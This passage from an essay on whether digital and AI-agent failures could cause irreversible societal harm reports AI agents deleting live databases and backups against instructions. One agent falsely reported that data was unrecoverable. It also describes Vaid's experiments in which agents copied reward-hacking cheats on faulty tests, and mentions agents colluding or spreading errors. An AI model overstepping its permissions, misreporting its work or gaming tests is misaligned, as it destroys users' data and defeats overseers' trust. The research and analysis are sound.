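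Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considered catastrophes that kill between 50 and 99.99 percent of people. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 survivors in many different places, and stored food would give some of them time to learn to grow more. She judged such a collapse very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. However, surviving is easier than rebuilding an industrial economy, and humans survived without one for most of their history.

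The philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, but worries about fuel. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he notes that the first industrial societies relied on easily reached coal, which people are using up. A society that collapsed after burning most of it might find it much harder to restart industry. Ord is less concerned, because abandoned mines and stockpiles would make some coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. Their disagreement is partly about when a collapse would happen, since mining keeps shrinking the supply.

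The historical record is not enough to settle whether a civilization would recover from a global collapse. *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (Haydn Belfield, 2023) combines research on past collapses with research on existential risk. Past collapses were regional, and survivors could usually trade with neighbours or learn from them, but a global collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours. On the other hand, survivors today would have engineering textbooks, which people rebuilding after past collapses lacked.

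A collapse that began with software should be among the easier ones to recover from. It would not darken the sky or poison the soil, and at the start every engineer, farmer and factory would still be there. Waldinger's study of German universities suggests that people matter more to recovery than buildings do. Companies keep many of their manuals and designs only on computers, so a failure that erased these would slow rebuilding. But technicians remember much of what they contained, libraries hold printed books, and people can take a surviving machine apart to see how it works.

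These advantages would shrink if the outage lasted long enough to cause famine, which could kill the engineers who run the power stations. A grid that twenty thousand specialists could restart in a month might take decades if most of them had died and the survivors had to train replacements.

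## Whether AI agents make past repairs a poor guide

Most of the recoveries described so far happened before organizations began letting AI agents write, run and repair their software. An agent can act in seconds, and a company may run hundreds that read and build on one another's work. If this changes how faults spread or how people fix them, past repairs may be a poor guide to future ones.

Those repairs usually had three things in common. The fault did no further damage once people found it, as when a supplier withdraws a faulty update. The people making the repairs did not depend on the system that had failed. And the fault could not reach some copies of the data. In Poland, however, the attackers were still in the heating plant's network when operators began restoring its controllers, and Indonesia had hardly any backups. When all three conditions hold, repair depends mostly on time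 and money.

### Agents that deleted live databases

The best-known accidents involve coding agents, which write programs and run commands for their users. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and recovered it.

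Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, came closer to a permanent loss in February 2026. He was using an agent with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers according to a file that lists what exists. He had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform started duplicating his existing servers. While removing the duplicates, the agent loaded the old file, which listed the real system, and had Terraform remove everything on the list.

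In his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev says this erased two and a half years of students' work and every backup he could see. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a backup he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Without it, he expected to lose the records of older courses for good. He admitted that he had "over-relied" on the agent, as Fortune (2026) also reported. But the agent had advised him to keep two projects separate, and he had combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

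In April 2026 another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and appeared to delete its backups too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent used a single command and caused a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

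Other owners were less fortunate. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a hobbyist called denseflux reported losing a database that had no backup, and the host declined, in an automated reply, to restore it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes an agent that mistook a live system for a test system. Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that an agent erased a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, though the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

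| Case | Owner's backups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Worked, although the agent reported otherwise | Data restored |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted with the database | Restored from a copy at Amazon |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Appeared to be gone | Restored by the host |
| Hobbyist, undated | None | Owner faced hours or days of re-entering data |
| Test system mix-up, July 2026 | Incomplete | Data partly restored |
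| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Failed | Editors had to recut the season from raw footage |

Early reports of permanent data loss were wrong in the first three cases, which is a reason to distrust such reports in general. The agents had enough access to delete the backups that Grigorev and PocketOS relied on, but the hosting companies had kept other copies that the agents could not reach. An agent working inside a hosting company, with that company's own access, might be able to erase both kinds of copy for thousands of customers, though none of these cases tested that possibility.

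The cases are also small. In the worst, a production company lost months of editing work, and most of the lost data was recovered. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells protection against such accidents, and the count can't be turned into a rate without the number of agents at work. The cases show that agents can delete live data and the nearest backups, but they don't show permanent harm to anything as large as a state service.

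### Cheating that spread between agents

A fault that passes from agent to agent might keep acting after people have found it, whereas an agent that deletes a database does its damage once. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one kind of misbehaviour spreads, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80 percent used a single OpenAI model.

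Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and shared a record of their teammates' code, in which any code that passed the tests was labelled as accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

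Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. In another, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. One likely reason is that other agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the copying.

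Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

Other results are more reassuring. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30. All 3,055 agents in the networks that went on to a second problem followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. Of the agents warned about a cheat, 20 percent cheated when it was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent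 when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

How easily the habit can be removed also depends on where it is stored. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the gap disappeared (39 percent compared with 32). The experiments did not alter the models, so an operator could presumably end the behaviour by closing the conversations and clearing the shared record. That would be harder if the agents' work had already entered a permanent memory or the training data for later models. Vaid calls the effect of such contamination an open problem.

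So finding a fault may no longer be enough to stop it, because operators may also have to remove every trace that other agents can read. But Vaid's agents were solving small programming puzzles over a few rounds, and their cheating destroyed nothing. The experiments show that misbehaviour can spread, but they don't show that it would survive a determined effort to remove it.

### When the repairers rely on AI

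The agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were both trying to fix something else when they deleted the databases. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make matters worse. People also make failures worse while trying to fix them, though an agent can make many more such mistakes in the same time. During Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

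A more serious problem arises if people need AI to understand what has gone wrong, because they may unknowingly rely on the system that failed. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical power company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a source that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

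Something similar happened without AI in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and disabled many of the tools its engineers would have used to reconnect them. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, and service returned after about six hours. Relying on the failed system slowed the repair but did not prevent it, because people could still reach the machines and knew how to fix them.

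A company whose agents write and maintain most of its code may have fewer people with that knowledge. If its usual AI service failed, it could switch to a competitor's model, but only if that model still worked. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. A backup AI is like a spare part in Manheim's model, and is much less useful if the same cause can break both the backup and the AI it replaces.

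### Predictions of cascades and collapse

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) write in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a mistake in an electricity grid run by many AI systems could cause a widespread blackout and bring a functioning society to a complete halt. They collected risks from earlier research and constructed two scenarios. In one, agents that trade electricity copy one another or keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. In the other, agents in a welfare system end up scoring citizens, although nobody designed them to.

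The scenarios show how a large failure could result from many small decisions. They don't include estimates of how often this would happen or how long the power would be out, and the blackout research showed that the length of an outage matters a great deal.

Darius and colleagues think the study closest to theirs is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Hammond's group distinguishes agents that fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude against people's interests. The report supports these categories with real examples and experiments, but most of the experiments are small, and the largest harms it discusses are projections.

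Reid and colleagues make the more limited claim that individually safe agents may not be safe together. They describe how agents can pass on one another's errors or agree on a wrong answer, and Vaid later found a strong form of this conformity in experiments. Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out how severe the consequences would be, because that depends on what an organization uses its agents for.

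In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the severity of 24 kinds of risk, including "multi-agent risks", which cover cascading failures. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and the experts saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations take no new precautions. They gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance even if organizations take practical precautions.

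A catastrophe in the survey need not be permanent. A loss of $100 billion qualifies, and natural disasters cost more than three times that in 2024 alone. The percentages don't separate such losses from outcomes that would be far closer to permanent, like worldwide authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

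Thapa and colleagues argue that shared models, data and suppliers can let a small failure spread between power, water, transport and other systems that look independent. They base this on published research, which they sorted under fifty questions. This is a good way to find possible routes for a cascade, but it can't show how likely one is. They also ask whether organizations have the staff and procedures to recover, which the other studies mostly don't cover.

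Experiments therefore support the claim that agents can spread errors, but the claim that these errors could bring down a society rests on scenarios, expert opinion and argument. The further claim that nobody could reverse such a failure has no more direct evidence here than in Kasirzadeh's work or the work on gradual disempowerment.

### Faster repair

AI can also speed up repair. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. The organizers had planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. The systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, taking about 45 minutes on average to submit a fix. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

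Planted flaws are easier to score than a confusing real outage, and attackers can use the same skills to break into systems. But a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone. Coding agents also weaken Manheim's argument that going back to old software gets harder as operating systems and hardware change. An agent that can translate an old program into a modern language makes the old version useful again.

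Rebuilding lost data could benefit even more, because much of the work is tedious. In the earlier bank example, AI systems could probably match most of the missing payments with other companies' records in hours. They could also read scanned deeds and flag any that conflict. Recovery that once took too many people to be worth attempting might become routine.

AI has even recovered text that had seemed lost forever. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal too fragile to unroll. In 2023, contestants in the Vesuvius Challenge used machine learning on X-ray scans to read more than 2,000 characters from inside one scroll. Calling a loss irreversible is therefore partly a prediction about future technology.

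But the ink was still there. No amount of intelligence can reconstruct the record of a cash payment that left no trace, and an AI system asked to fill the gap might invent a plausible entry, which would be harder to detect than a blank. Where evidence survives, AI will probably make reconstruction much faster, and sometimes reveal evidence that people couldn't read before.

The slowest part of a repair can be waiting for another company rather than writing code. Grigorev rebuilt his servers fairly quickly, then spent most of the 24 hours waiting for Amazon to restore the hidden backup, so a faster agent would have saved him little time. The outages at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS lasted about a day each, but two small cases aren't enough to tell whether repair is getting faster.

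Both companies learned from their accidents and made changes so that another would be less dangerous. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including those that agents request. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform, and every night his system builds a fresh database from the latest backup and checks that it can be read. These precautions cost little and would protect equally well against a careless employee.

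### Whether damage or repair is speeding up more

We can't tell from repair times alone whether damage or repair is gaining. Suppose a faulty agent damages 1,000 records an hour for ten hours before anyone stops it, staff then repair 500 an hour, and 1 percent of the damaged records can't be rebuilt from any source. The table compares this case with two futures in which AI makes both damage and repair ten times as fast.

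| | Before AI | Damage and repair ten times as fast | Fault also stopped ten times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records damaged per hour | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours until someone stops the fault | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total records damaged | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Records repaired per hour | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours of repair | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Records lost for good | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

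The numbers are invented, but they show how repair time can mislead. In the middle column, repair still takes 20 hours, but ten times as many records are permanently lost. Only stopping the fault sooner brings that loss back down. The most useful single measurement is therefore probably the time from the first damage until someone stops the fault. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the time from detection to containment, but that excludes damage done before anyone noticed.

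Insurers or regulators could collect these times for every serious failure, with and without agents, along with the share of data still missing a year later. They should also record whether the fault reached every copy the owner controlled. If agents cause more damage per failure but the missing share keeps falling, repair is improving faster than the damage is growing. If the missing share rises even as systems come back online faster, permanent losses are getting worse despite the quick recoveries that skeptics favour as evidence.

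Companies could test how much their repairers depend on AI by running the same recovery drill with and without their usual AI tools. If a team needs six hours with AI and nine without, AI speeds up the recovery but isn't essential to it. If the team can't finish without AI, the company needs either people who can or a second model that doesn't share the first one's suppliers and weaknesses.

Researchers could extend Vaid's networks to test whether a fault keeps causing damage after people find it. They could give the agents a practice database to maintain, plant a harmful habit in one agent, and let some of the others make repairs. The researchers could then delete every visible trace of the habit and count how many rounds passed before the damage stopped, first with 256 agents and then with 10,000. If the larger network recovered about as quickly, past repairs would still be a fair guide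 to future ones. If the damage kept returning, or grew faster than the agents could repair it, engineers would have to plan for a kind of failure that people have rarely had to repair.

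## How much a record without a catastrophe can prove

No known digital failure has done irreversible harm to a whole society, but this record is much too short to show that the risk is small. Geer (2015), a computer security specialist, recalls a 2008 talk that imagined the public's reply to repeated predictions of a digital Pearl Harbor: "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now." The imagined speaker adds that each day without one makes it more likely that it will never happen. Both points have some merit, but neither makes up for the short record.

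### What the clean record rules out

Surgeons face the same problem with a new operation that hasn't yet killed anyone. Even if the operation kills 10 percent of patients, there is an 8 percent chance that the first 24 will all survive. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible risk to be the one that would give a clean record a 5 percent chance.

Johansmeyer's dataset contains 24 cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024, and none did irreversible harm on this scale. Suppose each had the same chance p of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none did is then (1 − p)^24, and setting this equal to 5 percent gives

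p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives doctors a shortcut for estimating the upper limit on the risk of a disaster, which is about 3/n after n cases without one. The paper recommends the shortcut for more than 30 cases. For 24 cases, it gives 12.5 percent, slightly above the exact limit.

The 11.7 percent is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower. A best estimate also depends on what we believed before looking at the record. If we start by treating every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the estimate after 24 events without a catastrophe is 3.8 percent. Another standard starting point, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 percent, leads to 2 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends using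 all available information. Here that includes how backups work and how past repairs went, which is probably more informative than the count of 24.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. Slow corruption of a country's land titles could go unnoticed for decades, though nobody would overlook the country's collapse. Six of the 24 events happened in 2017 or later, so we can't yet say whether any of their effects will last ten years. Leaving those six out raises the ceiling to 15.3 percent. If harm has to last a century to count, all 24 events are too recent to show whether it occurred.

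### From 27 years to a century

If the true risk of a catastrophe were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of 27 years without one would be 0.995^27, or about 87 percent. But the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent.

| True risk per year | Chance of 27 clean years | Chance of at least one failure in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 39% |
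| 1% | 76% | 63% |
| 5% | 25% | 99% |
| 10% | 6% | more than 99.9% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but it hardly helps distinguish 0.5 percent from 0.1 percent. Suppose someone in 1998 thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent. After 27 years without a catastrophe, they should be about 80 percent confident in the lower figure. If the two options had been 0.5 and 0.1 percent, they should be only 53 percent confident in the lower one. Ruling out a risk of 0.5 percent a year at the 5 percent significance level would take about 600 years without a catastrophe.

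Geer's imagined speaker is right that each quiet day is evidence of a lower risk, but a day is very little evidence.

### Whether the events were independent and the risk constant

These calculations assume that the events were independent, but WannaCry and NotPetya, which struck within weeks of each other in 2017, both used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Whatever made one survivable probably helped with the other. Many of the early worms also spread in similar ways. If the 24 events provide only as much evidence as eight independent ones, the ceiling rises from 11.7 to 31 percent.

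The calculations also assume the risk stays the same from year to year. The next table uses invented numbers to compare a constant risk with one that rises and one that falls.

| Risk per year | Chance of 27 clean years so far | Chance of at least one failure in the next 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 87% | 13% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every nine years | 92% | 51% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every nine years | 89% | 1.5% |

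All three would probably have produced the clean record we have, but they imply very different futures. To choose between them, we need evidence about how the risk is changing.

Societies now depend on software for far more than they did in 1998, and are handing some of its upkeep to AI agents. The reinsurer Munich Re found that publicly reported ransomware attacks rose by nearly 50 percent in 2025, partly because attackers had automated their work, according to The Star's *Munich Re* (2026). But the number of attacks doesn't measure the damage each one does, and some of the rise could reflect better reporting.

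Johansmeyer interprets the trend in the opposite way, because the largest events have become rarer and cheaper. He accepts that a far more extreme catastrophe remains possible but thinks it is much less likely than people fear. The decline in cost depends partly on doubtful early estimates, but errors in those estimates wouldn't make today's dependence on software more dangerous than his data suggest.

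The clean record also depends on what attackers chose to do. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) argues that Stuxnet did little collateral damage because its makers worried about such damage and built in checks on which machines it would harm. An attacker who didn't care might have produced a very different result. Buchanan was responding to an argument that Stuxnet's limited effects meant officials need not fear lasting collateral damage from cyberattacks. Buchanan adds that "incomplete numbers lie," because much of what governments do to one another's computers is secret.

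This secrecy hides near misses better than it hides catastrophes, so we can be fairly sure that no cyberattack has permanently ruined a country, but we can't be sure how many have come close.

### Whether the worst is much worse than the past

Past losses are a good guide to future ones only if extreme events are rare enough. Adult heights meet this condition. After measuring a thousand people, we won't meet anyone ten times as tall as the tallest. Cyber losses may behave very differently, and a future loss could be many times larger than the largest on record.

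Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied incidents that exposed personal data. They found that the chance of an incident exposing at least V people's identities falls roughly as

1 ÷ V^b, with b ≈ 0.7.

An incident ten times as large is therefore only about five times as rare, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5. If b were 2, it would be a hundred times as rare. A distribution in which very large events stay this common is called heavy-tailed. When b is less than 1, the average never converges on a fixed value, because sooner or later a new incident is far larger than everything before it. Maillart and Sornette calculate that total losses grow faster than the length of the record. With b at 0.7, a record twice as long would contain about 2.7 times the losses.

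*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found a similar pattern in money lost to cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020, across most industries and types of risk.

The value of b matters for the argument over the Lloyd's scenario. Johansmeyer's dataset has two events of about $73 billion, SoBig and MyDoom, or roughly one every 13 or 14 years. A loss of $3.5 trillion is 48 times as large. If b were 0.7, a loss that size would be about 15 times as rare, or one in 200 years. If b were 2, it would be one in 31,000 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the 0.7 comes from stolen identities rather than dollars and the estimates for the two worms are shaky. But they show that a loss isn't absurd merely because it is far larger than any in the record.

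Heavy tails also make a decline in severity less reassuring. Even if the risk never changed, the costliest of 24 events would be as likely to come early as late, and if it came early, severity would seem to fall afterward. But heavy tails can't easily explain why 14 of the 24 events came in the first seven years, so the fall in frequency is probably real unless the early estimates are badly inflated.

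Skeptics have two good replies. Even a heavy tail has an upper limit, since a company can't lose more records than it holds. The tail also measures the size of a loss, not whether people can repair it. SoBig may have cost $73 billion, but it did no known permanent harm.

### Whether survivors see a misleading record

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record look too safe. Their model has two numbers: P, the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q, the chance that humans would survive it. For people alive today, the chance that their own past contains the catastrophe is

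PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

In one example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. The chance that survivors find such an eruption in their past million years is then 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 percent. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history alone would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, this error grows without limit.

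Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there were 1,000 safe worlds, and 1,000 dangerous ones where 90 percent of civilizations had died out. Every surviving civilization would have a past without a fatal catastrophe, but 1,000 of the survivors would live on safe worlds and only 100 on dangerous ones, so a survivor would have good reason to think their world is safe. Thomas argues that this effect exactly offsets the one Ćirković and colleagues describe, and that a long historical record is about as reliable a guide to risk as a long series of tosses is to a coin's bias. The argument assumes that we can reason about chances in the usual way even when they affect how many observers exist. Thomas acknowledges a reason to doubt this assumption but doesn't think it is a good one.

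We don't have to settle this dispute to judge digital failures, because nearly all of them would leave survivors. If humans had a 99 percent chance of surviving the catastrophe in the example, the formula would give just under 50 percent, almost exactly the true figure. People would also survive an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia, though they might not be free to write about it. The shadow matters only for a digital failure that caused extinction, and Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers that humans create.

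### Which events to compare

Johansmeyer's 24 events are one possible comparison class, or set of past cases used to judge a new one, and the earlier sections contain others.

| Comparison class | Record | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Costly outbreaks and outages | 24 events, none of which changed the course of a society | A ceiling of 11.7 percent per event |
| National losses of government data | Four recent cases, none on that scale, though South Korea lost many files for good | A ceiling of 53 percent per event |
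| Organizations that ended after a digital failure | Five cases, none of which came back as an independent organization | No rate, because they are included only because they ended |
| Seizures of power | Some rulers kept power for decades, but none is known to have gained it through a digital failure | Some gains last, but software may rarely provide the opening |

Skeptics tend to choose the outbreaks, which were digital and often affected many countries. But the outbreaks mostly disrupted services, which are the easiest layer to repair. People who expect lasting harm tend to choose lost archives or seizures of power, where permanent harm is much more common, but most of those had physical or political causes. The relevant cases are digital failures that damaged something hard to rebuild, and no class contains many of them.

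Counting smaller incidents too would not strengthen the skeptics' case. If the record held 2,400 events without a catastrophe instead of 24, the ceiling on the risk per event would fall from about 12 percent to about 0.1 percent. But there would also be a hundred times as many events each year, so the ceiling on the yearly risk would still be about 11 percent. Only a record that covers more years or more separate societies can lower it.

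Skeptics have a better argument if they count countries separately. About 190 countries have each gone 27 years without such a failure, which makes roughly 5,100 country-years. The 3/n rule then gives a ceiling of about 0.06 percent a year for a single country, or just under 6 percent a century, much lower than the figure for the world. But this calculation assumes that countries fail independently, and many share software suppliers. Many also had few digital records to lose in 1998.

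Another approach is to estimate the probability of each step separately, such as the chance that a failure gives somebody an opening and the chance that they keep what they gain. This uses several classes at once. But if the records contain no instance of any step, multiplying the upper bounds on the steps' probabilities gives a figure that is too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

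### What experts expect

With so few extreme events to study, insurers and researchers often ask experts instead. The deadline for one such forecast has passed. Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) surveyed 1,642 people on whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would cause widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself. Pew defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Some 61 percent said yes.

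Those who said yes were probably wrong. The most expensive attack of the following decade in Johansmeyer's dataset was NotPetya, which cost $13 billion across many countries. It would pass the money threshold only on RAND's upper estimate of $57 billion. The 39 percent who said no had expected better security and fear of retaliation to prevent the worst.

This failed prediction counts against the pessimists, but not heavily. Pew invited experts to volunteer rather than taking a representative sample, and a person who thought an attack 55 percent likely counted the same as one who was certain. One respondent answered yes but wrote that he would not say a major attack would have caused widespread harm, only that the risks would be there. Warnings can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. American banks, for example, built their emergency vaults after an exercise showed what a wiper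 attack might do to them.

The question didn't cover permanence either. By Johansmeyer's figures, SoBig and MyDoom had each passed the financial threshold a decade earlier without doing lasting harm to any nation.

CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports a 2025 survey of 93 cybersecurity specialists. Most thought a severe malware outbreak could infect a quarter of the world's systems, with 15 percent fully compromised. They did not foresee an event that fully compromised more than half. They expected a broad outage at a cloud provider, which rents computing to other companies, to last hours or days, and thought one lasting more than 72 hours was unlikely but possible. A typical company would lose about 1 percent of its yearly revenue from a one-day outage at its most important provider.

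These answers fit the skeptics' view that services return quickly. But the summary doesn't estimate how much data would be permanently lost, which would depend mostly on how often the malware reached every copy of a record.

*The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, by Eling, describes a model of how an attack on one industry affects others that depend on it. Eling and two colleagues applied it to six extreme scenarios in the United States. The largest estimated loss, from an attack on hospitals, was $62 billion, or 0.3 percent of US GDP. The lowest estimate for the same attack was $6.2 billion, largely because it assumed a different hospital recovery time. The model takes recovery time as an input, so its results aren't evidence about whether recovery might fail.

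Lloyd's didn't model a permanent loss either, and the probabilities it gives for its payment-system attack scenario are ambiguous. It gives the mildest of three versions a 3.32 percent chance and the worst a 0.12 percent chance. Lloyd's says these are chances over the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, which would mean about 3.3 percent every year.

Twenty-seven years without a catastrophe can't refute the estimate, whether it covers one year or five. If the mildest version had a 3.3 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 27 years would be 40 percent. If it had a 3.32 percent chance over five years, the chance of seeing none would be 83 percent.

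A survey about permanence would have to ask experts how much stays lost after a failure. It could ask how likely it is that some country will lose a national register to a digital failure before 2035 and still be missing at least a tenth of the entries ten years later. Nobody could fully score the answers until 2045. The experts' predictions could be checked much sooner if the survey asked what would still be missing after one year.
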